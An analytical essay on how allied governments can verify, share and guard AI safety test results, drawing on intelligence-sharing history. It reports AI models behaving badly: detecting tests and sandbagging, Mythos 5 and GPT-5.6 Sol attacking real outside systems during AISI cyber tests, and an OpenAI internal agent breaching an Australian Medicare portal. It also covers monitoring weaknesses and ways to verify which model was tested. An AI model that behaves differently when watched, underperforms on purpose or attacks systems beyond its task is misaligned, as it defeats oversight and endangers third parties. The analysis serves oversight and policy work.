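Before the Iraq war, American intelligence agencies relied on a source they could not properly check. The source, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans called Curveball, had sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his account, but the Germans would not let American officers question him.

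In October 2002 the American agencies stated with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had such laboratories. That autumn a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. Secretary of State Colin Powell still presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported on the failure. It found that nearly all the agencies' information about the mobile laboratories had come from Curveball, who had made it up. The DIA had passed on his reports without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. Satellite pictures showed a wall where he had described trucks driving in and out, but analysts dismissed it as Iraqi deception. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and the agencies withdrew his reports two months later.

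Other sources seemed to support Curveball in the 2002 estimate. The DIA had already identified one of them as a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn that source's report. AI safety assessments can create the same false impression of agreement. If a developer, the US government and two allies all describe a model as low-risk, a minister may count four assessments when only the developer ran any tests. Officials should trace each statement back to the people who tested the model. Testers who find a fault in their work should tell every government that received the results.

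The comparison is weaker in other respects. Because testers can repeat a test, a false result is unlikely to last as long as Curveball's story did. The risk is greatest before release, when a state without access can't repeat the tests. A developer also has little reason to invent results, because its own staff or a later tester could expose it. Leaving something out is much easier and often legitimate.

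### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much an omission can matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. The three METR researchers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version omitted.

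The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld material included examples that made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

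A state that saw only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. It would have trusted the monitoring too much, and might have kept doing so as the models improved. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the finding goes out of date quickly, and an official reading in December about July's models should already discount it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides this part of the case into eight numbered claims, which at least makes such a correction easy to apply. For example, the claim that the company would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment presumably depends heavily on monitoring, while the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities does not. A reader who learns that the monitoring is weak can therefore see that the first claim is the one to doubt, but only someone who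 has seen the withheld examples can tell them that it is weak.

The October review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. METR got much deeper access in November, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from benefiting.

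The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An allied government would want to know whether they had, but it cannot settle the question from the public evidence.

Redactions don't always hide something important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that the companies had withheld nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which METR read an unredacted version, found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly. A state can't tell by itself whether a redaction hides something important,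 so it should ask that any reviewer with fuller access be free to say whether the missing material matters and whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

### Testing open-weight models

A state can already avoid these negotiations by downloading an open-weight model. It then has white-box access for as long as it likes, and it can compare digital fingerprints of the files to check that other testers have the same model.

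Testing open-weight models can also give a government a rough idea of what closed models can do. AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and that capabilities double every four months. If so, the best closed models are ahead by a factor of about 2 to 3.4. A government could measure the best open model and multiply the result by that factor to decide how urgently its hospitals need better defences.

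But such an estimate is a forecast and doesn't check any developer's claim. It also assumes steady progress, and a model can suddenly succeed at a task that earlier models failed. A state that had studied only a model like GPT-5.6 Sol might have expected Zero Energy to resist attack for some time, but GPT-6 Astra broke in. The gap may differ in biology, and it would widen if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

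### Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

Both sides have secrets in a test of a closed model. The company wants to protect its weights, and the state may have questions about real pathogens or about weaknesses in its own power grid. A secure enclave can in principle protect both. It is a part of a computer that encrypts what it is working on, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test would go roughly as follows:

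1. The company and the state inspect the test program and agree on it.
2. The chip signs a statement of exactly which program it has loaded. Engineers call this attestation.
3. Both sides check the signature. The company then sends in its encrypted weights, and the state its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and erases everything else.

Attestation would show that the test ran as described and, with a fingerprint of the weights, which model was tested. It would not show whether the elicitation was good. The transcripts could help the state judge that, but an enclave that released only a score would destroy them. A better design would send the transcripts to the state, which wrote the questions, and keep them from the company. The company might then worry that the state was collecting answers to train a copy of the model, so it would probably insist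 on limiting how many the state could collect.

The technology is still young. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, tried the idea with AISI and Anthropic in 2024, using a small public model in place of a secret one. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before testers can rely on them at scale, and note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Agent tests are even harder because the model has to work with many computers outside the enclave.

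Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also extracted secrets from enclaves, and a company that hosts the test in its own data centre has that access. The ally would also have to trust the chip's maker, which is likely to be American too.

A mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for producing such proofs. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed fingerprint of the weights. It can then prove that an answer came from the committed model without revealing the weights. If AISI recorded the commitment during its tests, a hospital in Canada could later confirm that it was using the same model. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside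 evaluator otherwise has no way to confirm which model is in use.

Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but producing one takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally, which makes it impractical for any provider to prove every answer. If customers asked for proof of one answer in a thousand, chosen at random, the provider would need roughly 7–9% more computing. By the same arithmetic as in the hospital example, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that secretly used another model for 1% of its answers.

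The prototype has gaps, and Anthropic does not promise that the running code exactly matches the published protocol. The proof also covers only the weights, so a company could weaken a separate safety filter without changing the commitment. A valid proof would also not show whether the original testers had tried hard enough.

### Exchanged observers

Someone who sits with the testers can notice things that a proof can't record, such as an engineer's private doubts about a broken tool. The best precedent is METR's access to Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors. They also got company computers and a workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

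The amount of work should not prevent governments from doing something similar. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study of research speed took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews. That is little more than half a year's work for one person. But the staff have to understand how laboratories train and test models, and the company has to trust them. A small institute may have only one or two suitable people.

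An allied government's observer could also lose access overnight. The June export-control order would have shut out a Japanese or British observer along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. If American testers also worked in the ally's institute, Washington might be more reluctant to issue such an order again.

Observers may not be able to prove what they learn. METR could tell the public that its most informative evidence was missing, but could not show that evidence. A Canadian observer bound by similar terms might be allowed to tell a minister that an assessment was weak, but not why. The minister could act on that advice if they trusted the observer, but other governments would have much less reason to.

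### Models that recognise a test

Transcripts, proofs and observers are all of limited use if a model behaves differently in tests. Some models can detect that they are being tested, as the Network's testers found in their fraud exercise. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and one that fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, will look less capable. If the model was sandbagging, the 50 failed attacks on the hospital network would all have the same cause, so they would not count as independent attempts and the 6% limit would be invalid.

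Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research wondered whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived testers partly because it knew it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which limits its August assessment. It is also getting harder, for other reasons, to measure how well models can do AI research, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

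White-box access is the most direct remedy, because it lets testers look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal calculations. Researchers have had some success with this on open-weight models. A recipient state could develop the technique on models it has downloaded and then offer it to American testers, who also need it.

A state can also learn from its own use of a model. Its ministries and hospitals can record what the model does in real work, where signs of a test are less likely to affect its behavior. These records will come too late for advance warning, but if they show the model taking forbidden actions more often than the developer's tests predicted, the state will have good evidence that the tests missed something.

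## Do more partners mean more leaks?

Most of what helps an ally check an assessment, such as transcripts, internal reports and observers inside the laboratory, also exposes secrets to more people. A host that would rather share less can use simple arithmetic to argue that more partners mean more leaks. If each partner independently has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, the chance of at least one leak among nine partners is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If the host has a 10% chance of its own, adding the nine partners raises the total to about 25%.

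These percentages are invented, but they change in the right direction, because nobody can leak a secret they never received. The same arithmetic also shows other steps the host could take.

| Who holds the secret | Yearly chance of at least one serious leak |
|---|---|
| Host only | 10% |
| Host and two partners | 13.6% |
| Host and nine partners | 25.0% |
| Host and nine partners, after the host halves its own risk | 20.8% |

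By halving its own risk, the host would do almost as much good as by dropping three of the nine partners.

The calculation treats every leak as equally harmful. If losing a model's weights does 1,000 times as much harm as losing an early test score, a 0.1% chance of losing the weights is as bad as being certain to lose the score. The calculation also assumes that every partner holds the same material. A host that gave the dangerous details to two partners and a summary to the other seven would face a 13.6% risk of the details leaking.

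The risks are also not independent. If all nine partners kept the secret on one shared computer system with a 2% chance of a break-in and had no other weak point, the total would be only 11.8%, but a single break-in would expose everything. Faults in AI testing can spread in the same way. The four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems all happened in tests built by one evaluation partner. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Several allies that hired the same testing firm could therefore suffer the same accident.

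### Six leaks and how the allies responded

Britain had cleared Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, for atomic work, and the Americans accepted that clearance when he joined the wartime bomb project. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spies saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Congress had already ended nuclear cooperation with Britain through the McMahon Act before he was caught, but his arrest in February 1950 wrecked talks about restoring it. Two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, had also given the Soviets information about the bomb.

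**The Cambridge spies** were five Britons who worked for Moscow from the 1930s. Donald Maclean handled atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington, and Kim Philby later served there as MI6's link with the CIA. They betrayed diplomatic secrets, operations and agents, though historians still argue about how many deaths Philby caused. After Maclean and Guy Burgess fled to Moscow in 1951, the CIA insisted that Britain recall Philby. Britain also stepped up background checks on officials in sensitive posts, partly to satisfy Washington.

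**Jeffrey Delisle**, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in January 2012. He worked in Halifax with access to a network that the Five Eyes shared, so he could sell allies' reports as well as Canada's. The FBI had warned Canadian police about him. Canada tightened its security after the case. Canadian officials feared that allies would share less intelligence, but no ally announced that it would.

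In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an American contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a huge collection of files, including tens of thousands of British documents. The leak also harmed partners that had not mishandled the files. When newspapers reported that Australia had tried to monitor the Indonesian president's phone, Indonesia recalled its ambassador and suspended some military and police cooperation with Australia. The NSA tightened its controls on system administrators, and none of the other Five Eyes governments publicly stopped sharing intelligence with it.

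In April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had posted classified documents to an online chat group, apparently to impress its members. The documents described weaknesses in Ukraine's air defences and showed that the United States had been spying on friendly governments, including South Korea's. The Pentagon reduced the number of people who received such reports, and the allies continued to share intelligence.

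In **the Manchester leak**, by contrast, American officials gave the press information that a smaller partner's police had shared. After a bomber killed 22 people at a concert in May 2017, American news organisations named him before British police wanted him named, and *The New York Times* published photographs of the bomb's remains. The police said the leaks had harmed their investigation and distressed the victims' families. They stopped sharing evidence about the attack with the United States, then resumed about a day later after receiving assurances.

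In three of the six cases the main leak came from the United States, in two from Britain and in one from Canada. Only the Manchester police cut off the Americans, for about a day and over one investigation. Britain was punished more seriously after Fuchs, although the atomic talks were already in difficulty.

Six famous cases can't show which country leaks most. The United States has far more people with access to secrets than its partners, so it would have more leaks even if its staff were equally careful. Leaks to newspapers also become public at once, whereas a successful spy may never be found. But the cases suggest that the number of people matters more than the number of governments. If one person in 10,000 leaks each year, the yearly risk of a leak from 500 American staff who know a secret is about 5%, and adding an ally's 20 testers raises it by about 0.2 percentage points.

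### What could leak from an AI test

An institute that tests a frontier model may hold several kinds of sensitive material.

| Material | What a thief could do with it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately and train away its refusals | Almost nothing, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Access credentials | Use the model on the company's servers, perhaps without safeguards | The company can cancel them once it notices |
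| Elicitation methods | Draw out dangerous abilities, perhaps from other models too | The company can retrain the model or add filters, with partial success |
| Vulnerabilities found | Attack the software, or get past the model's safeguards | A fix, once people have installed it |
| Commercial plans | Copy a feature or bring forward a rival launch | The launch itself, after which most of the secret is public |

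Thurnherr classes model weights and pre-release test results as equally restricted, but the harm from a leaked result fades, while stolen weights stay useful until better models are freely available. A host could therefore share an unreleased model's test results with many more partners than it would trust with the weights.

In most outside tests, the company keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers. The tester sends prompts over a network and gets back only the answers. If someone steals the tester's password, the company can block it, cap the number of requests or switch off the model. The thief may also get caught, because every use of the model goes through the company's computers. Someone who steals the weights can work on the model for years without further contact with the company.

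Testing through a remote interface can still leak information. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of bypassed safeguards as high even when a tester can only send prompts, because each attempt may reveal what works. They rate the risk of model theft as medium. An attacker could collect enough answers to train an imitation, and researchers have recovered part of one commercial model through its interface. But imitating a large model takes a great many answers, and a company can watch for unusual numbers of requests. Under an early compromise with Britain, the laboratories kept no logs of AISI's tests, which makes such monitoring harder. A company could keep to that compromise and still count the requests, as long as it didn't record their contents.

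If the European Commission uses its legal power to require access to the weights, it could reduce the risk of a leak by having its testers examine them on the company's secured computers, without taking a copy to Brussels.

### Two leaks through authorised outsiders

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights. Within about a week, anyone could download the complete model through the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute this to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta could vet the researchers it chose, but it could not control who downloaded the files once they had spread.

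The other leak, of Claude Mythos Preview, began the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. A small group from a private online forum got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), relaying Bloomberg. The group found the model partly by using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Two weeks after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

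As far as is publicly known, the group could use Mythos but did not get its weights. That is a serious failure for a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, but a far more limited one than Meta's. Outside testing continued, with AISI examining a newer version of Mythos in May.

About 50 companies had access to Mythos Preview in April. If each had a 2% yearly chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one would be about 64%, and adding an allied institute with the same risk would raise it by less than one percentage point. A host worried mainly about leaks would do better to check the companies' contractors than to exclude the institute. But an institute that tests the model without safeguards may need a more dangerous version than the companies receive, so a leak from the institute could be worse.

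There appears to be no public report of weights or credentials leaking through a government testing institute. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the institutes are safe, because the first is only three years old and a company or government might keep a leak quiet.

### Accidents during a test

Besides leaks, wider testing brings the risk that the models being tested will act against real people outside the test. The AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions in its July 2026 incident, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people noticed that something was wrong.

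Besides publishing its report, AISI notified the people and organisations affected and planned an independent review by METR. It acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risks of its test conditions quickly enough as models improved, and had not designed its monitoring to watch the tests as they ran. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. By then it had tightened limits on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed the design of its tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

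Better containment reduces the danger, but the problem lies partly in the models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. Another institute could therefore have a similar accident with a different company's model.

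Private testers have had accidents too. One of them, Irregular, told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models the day after AISI discovered its own incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the AISI incident and the three that Anthropic had disclosed by then to both a failure of operational security and faults in how the models behave.

Every time testers run a model with its safeguards off, there is another chance of such an accident, so if nine institutes each run a dangerous test, there are nine times as many chances as if one did. The allies could instead let one well-equipped institute run the test and send everyone the transcripts. That would reduce the risk of an accident, but more people would hold sensitive records, and the other institutes would have to accept one institute's elicitation. The allies might reasonably have one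 institute run the most dangerous tests and share the results, and repeat only the safer ones.

No public evidence links the July incident to AISI's later loss of access. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, AISI was still receiving other companies' models before release, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI, whose model had also misbehaved, thanked AISI for its partnership and looked forward to more work together. The American broadcaster WDEZ describes Anthropic's pause in outside cyber tests as a response to the incidents in a private tester's environment. Anthropic also briefly stopped its internal tests, so the pause was not aimed at foreign testers.

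### What the remedies cost a smaller partner

Governments have usually responded to leaks by sharing information with fewer people, vetting those people more carefully, giving them less detail or making partners meet a common security standard. Each measure can reduce the risk but tends to burden small partners more than large ones.

A smaller group of partners is the simplest to arrange, but the host would probably choose those it already trusts, most likely Britain first. Singapore or Kenya would hear later or not at all, and couldn't build the track record that might get them admitted. The host would also lose testers who might notice what its own staff had missed, such as a weak safeguard in Kiswahili.

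Clearances give the host some assurance about individuals, but Fuchs, Philby, Delisle, Snowden and Teixeira all had official permission to see secrets. Clearances are also slow, and nationality rules can exclude foreign-born scientists, whom a small country may need most. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted good technical staff despite paying less than private companies. A new institute that combined lower salaries with a long wait for clearance would lose some candidates. If only two of its staff could judge a frontier model and one could not get clearance, it would lose half that expertise.

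With graded releases, the host gives each partner only the detail it needs. A summary is enough to warn a partner, but the partner can't check the summary without the transcripts. The host could share the transcripts with the dangerous passages removed, though someone would have to remove them in the busy weeks before a launch.

Hurel and colleagues recommend a joint security standard and a check on each evaluator's security before it gets access. The rules would be the same for everyone, but following them would take a larger share of a small institute's budget, because much of the expense is the same whether an institute has ten staff or 300. If a secure testing facility cost A$2 million a year, it would take about 27% of the Australian institute's budget and 1.5% of AISI's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also helped AISI rebuild its test environment after July. An institute without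 a strong security agency behind it would have to buy that help or stop testing for longer.

Small partners could share a facility, or work in a larger ally's. A Canadian team might bring its own questions to AISI's secured computers and take home only the results. That would save most of the cost of a separate facility and leave fewer places to protect, but either London or Washington could then turn the Canadians away.

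A smaller partner should also ask for the standard to bind the host. Australia had no control over which American contractors could read its files before Snowden copied them, but its ambassador had to deal with the Indonesians. In an AI agreement, the host could promise to limit how many of its own staff and contractors see an ally's test questions, and to tell the ally promptly if any questions leak. An ally whose questions cover weaknesses in its own power grid has as much reason as Washington to worry about leaks by its partner.

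## Who decides what may be done with a shared finding?

A partner can keep a secret and still disagree with its supplier about how to use it. Suppose AISI tells Canada's institute in confidence that an unreleased model can take over a type of controller common in water plants. The Canadians will want to warn the plants, and perhaps a regulator and the public. Under originator control, they need AISI's permission to do so, and AISI may need the company's.

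### How a caveat works

Intelligence agencies usually write the caveat on the report. Typically the recipient may not pass the report on, declassify it or use it in court without the originator's consent. Officials call the ban on onward sharing the "third-party rule". The rule can apply within one government too, so a spy agency may be unable to show a foreign report to its own country's police.

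A recipient that wants to do more sends a request through the liaison office, explaining what it wants to release, to whom and why. The originator can agree, refuse or offer a less revealing version. American agencies often prepare such a version in advance. They put a line across the report and write a summary below it. Recipients may share this summary, called a tearline, more widely. In the water-plant case, the text above the line might describe the model and the attack, while the tearline would name the controller and the setting to change.

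Originators sometimes refuse permission to use a finding because acting on it can reveal its source. In the Second World War, the British often knew from decrypted messages where Axis supply ships would sail in the Mediterranean. Before attacking, they sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the crews to see, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft and keep trusting its codes. A government without such a cover story may have to refrain from acting on what it knows.

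An AI institute can often avoid this problem by retesting. Once the model is on sale, the Canadians can run their own attack on the controller and own the result. AISI might object that they knew where to look only because of its confidential report. An agreement should therefore state whether a partner may retest a released model and publish what it finds.

### Maher Arar and the missing caveats

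Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, came to the attention of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the September 2001 attacks because he had met a man they were investigating. The police asked American border officials to look out for Arar and his wife, and described both, without basis, as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. In April 2002 the police gave American agencies the investigation's entire database without caveats. The database included material from other agencies that had not agreed to the transfer.

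That September, American officials detained Arar in New York on his way home to Canada. They sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him and held him for almost a year. Justice Dennis O'Connor led a public inquiry and reported in 2006 that there was no evidence Arar had committed any offence. The US government did not take part in the inquiry, but O'Connor concluded that American officials had very likely relied on Canadian information when they sent Arar to Syria. Canada apologised in 2007 and paid him C$10.5 million.

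Some of the officers had believed that the emergency suspended the normal rules on caveats. O'Connor recommended that the police always attach written caveats and check that information is relevant and accurate before sharing it. A caveat could not have forced the Americans to comply, but they would have been expected to ask before using the files to deport someone, which would have given Canada a chance to object.

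AI companies may create similar files. A developer that notices someone asking its model about a dangerous pathogen might report the account to its government, which might tell an ally. The user could be a terrorist or a virologist, so the report needs a note on how reliable it is and a warning not to detain or deport anyone based on it alone.

### Binyam Mohamed and the seven paragraphs

In 2008, lawyers for Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain and was in American custody at Guantánamo Bay, asked the High Court in London for British documents that could support his claim that he had confessed under torture. The judges ruled largely in his favour but left seven paragraphs out of their public judgment. These summarised what American agencies had told British intelligence about his treatment, including sleep deprivation, shackling and threats.

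David Miliband, the foreign secretary, argued that publishing the paragraphs would break the "control principle", the British name for originator control, and that Washington would then share less. The High Court accepted his argument in February 2009 but reversed itself in October. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, largely because an American judge had publicly accepted Mohamed's account. The appeal judges gave the control principle great weight but did not treat it as absolute. The White House said it was deeply disappointed by the decision.

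The paragraphs contained much that embarrassed two governments but little that would help an enemy. Parliament then strengthened the originator's position through the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stops courts from ordering the release of intelligence material to people who, like Mohamed, need it for a case elsewhere. The Act also lets judges in civil cases consider secret evidence that one side never sees.

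A host could use a caveat in the same way to hide an American model's weak safeguards. To make this harder, an ally can ask for terms that require the originator to give a reason for each caveat and that end the caveat once the same information is public.

### Withholding intelligence on boats in the Caribbean

The smaller partner can also set conditions on information it supplies. In November 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported that Britain had stopped telling the United States about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Britain had for years helped the US Coast Guard intercept smugglers, but it thought the US military strikes on these boats were illegal and did not want to be complicit. According to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, the suspension had begun more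 than a month before Bertrand's report, and the strikes had killed 83 people.

Britain never confirmed the story, but Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* reports that Downing Street did not deny it. A spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025) declined to discuss intelligence matters. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, dismissed the story.

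Canada reportedly chose a caveat. It planned to keep working with the Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). The caveat preserved the useful part of the partnership, but Canada would have had trouble finding out whether the Americans complied. An analyst who has read a Canadian report still knows what it said when another agency asks where the boats are. Withholding intelligence is more reliable, and others have done it too. Himes and Castro (2025), two members of the US Congress, cited the heads of the Dutch intelligence services, who had said publicly that they were sharing less with Washington.

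The American strikes continued. Britain and Canada could use their conditions to stay out of an operation they objected to, but apparently not to stop it.

AISI might one day want a similar condition. Its records of how models break into well-defended networks would interest American military hackers as well as the people who defend hospital networks. Britain could share the records for defensive use only, but if the US government ignored that condition, Britain could do little except withhold future records.

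### Four uses for one finding

The Canadian institute has four obvious options for the water-plant finding, and its partners could reasonably set a different condition for each.

| Use | Why the originator might refuse | A workable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the result | Attackers learn of the weakness, and the company loses control of the news | Wait for the patch or the model's release, with a latest date |
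| Warn the water plants | Hundreds of people hear about the weakness | Name the controller and the remedy, and leave out the model and the method |
| Tell a regulator | The company may refuse the next test | Let the regulator open its own inquiry without using the result as evidence |
| Tell another Network member | The originator can't judge how well that member keeps secrets | Ask the originator to tell that member directly |

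The strongest case is for warning the plants, because their operators can act immediately and need very few details. Publication can usually wait a few weeks.

Getting permission takes time and may fail. Suppose the Canadians need consent from AISI, the company and the US government. If each independently agrees nine times in ten, the Canadians will get all three about 73% of the time. If each takes a week to answer and the Canadians have to ask one at a time, the model may already be on sale when the third answer arrives three weeks later. The partners would do better to agree on standing permissions before any test begins, above all for warnings.

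### Who reviews a result before publication

Most of what is publicly known about companies' rights over test reports comes from METR. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. The same evaluator and company can agree to different terms for different work. Anthropic kept a veto over one METR review and gave it up for another analysis.

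Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish its detailed testing agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may delay or edit a government's findings. System cards don't settle the question, because each developer writes its own card and chooses which outside results to include. If a card has AISI's results on a model's behaviour but none on hacking, AISI may have run no hacking tests, or the company may have left the results out.

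Some review by the developer is sensible because it can catch a mistake about which version the testers used, or a sentence that would help an attacker. A veto is more harmful because it can distort the whole published record. Suppose testers examine ten models and find weak safeguards in five. If the companies approve all five favourable reports but only three of the unfavourable ones, readers will see problems in three of eight reports, or 38%, when the true figure is 50%. An institute could prevent much of this distortion by announcing every test it begins and stating whether the company may correct, redact or block the report.

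### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can. At a minimum they should explain what a test was for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflict of interest. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 89%, and a reader who knows this can see that a rival's score of 87 is weak evidence that the rival is better.

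The institute would withhold dangerous test data, ways of defeating safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. Testers could still describe how they wrote and checked a secret set of questions about biological weapons, and publish harmless examples. Readers could then judge the test without learning anything about weapons.

How much an evaluator shares also depends on who is asking. The public would get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and Network members, could get more sensitive material under controls. The developer might need every detail of a weakness to repair it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would let testers send jailbreak methods securely to Network members. Thurnherr was more cautious and would decide case by case whether the whole Network should get detailed methods.

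The Canadian proposal is a good guide for an institute that is free to decide how to share its findings. It has no rule for findings that arrive with restrictions set by someone else, and a recipient state's most valuable findings will often carry such restrictions. It also doesn't cover infrastructure operators, who may not be trusted with jailbreak methods but need more detail than the public gets. A tearline version of the finding, with the methods removed, would suit them well.

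### Voluntary tests and regulators

A company that volunteers a model for testing takes a legal risk if the testers can pass their findings to a regulator. Suppose early testing is worth £3 million to the company but has a 10% chance of uncovering a breach of the rules and leading to a £50 million fine that the company would otherwise have escaped. The expected fine is £5 million, so the company would do better to refuse the test, and then neither the regulator nor anyone else would learn anything from it.

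Australia already limits how officials can use shared reports in cybersecurity. Officials who receive a voluntary report of a cyber incident generally can't use it to penalise the company that sent it, although a regulator can still get the same facts through its own powers. A government review after the Medicare breach suggested exploring similar protection for AI incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such a rule gives companies a reason to report early, but reporting a fault doesn't rule out a penalty for it.

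The opposite approach is to make testing compulsory instead of relying on companies to cooperate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither disclosure of incidents nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

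Powers to compel companies at home can make it harder to get findings from abroad. Once Australia's planned regulator is operating, a company that voluntarily gives AISI access to a model might ask it not to share the results with the Australian government. Even if AISI did share them, the third-party rule would oblige Australia's institute not to pass them on. The best compromise is probably to let the institute receive confidential findings, bar the regulator from using them as evidence, and give the regulator strong powers to investigate for itself. Warnings about immediate danger should be exempt from all these restrictions.

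### Ninety-two days from breach to prime minister

Caveats govern findings that someone has decided to share. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, and nobody told Australia for almost three months. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. It was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

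| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
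| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it looked back through billions of training and test runs, and then took another 29 days to send the email. It apologised for the breach and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), the company admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

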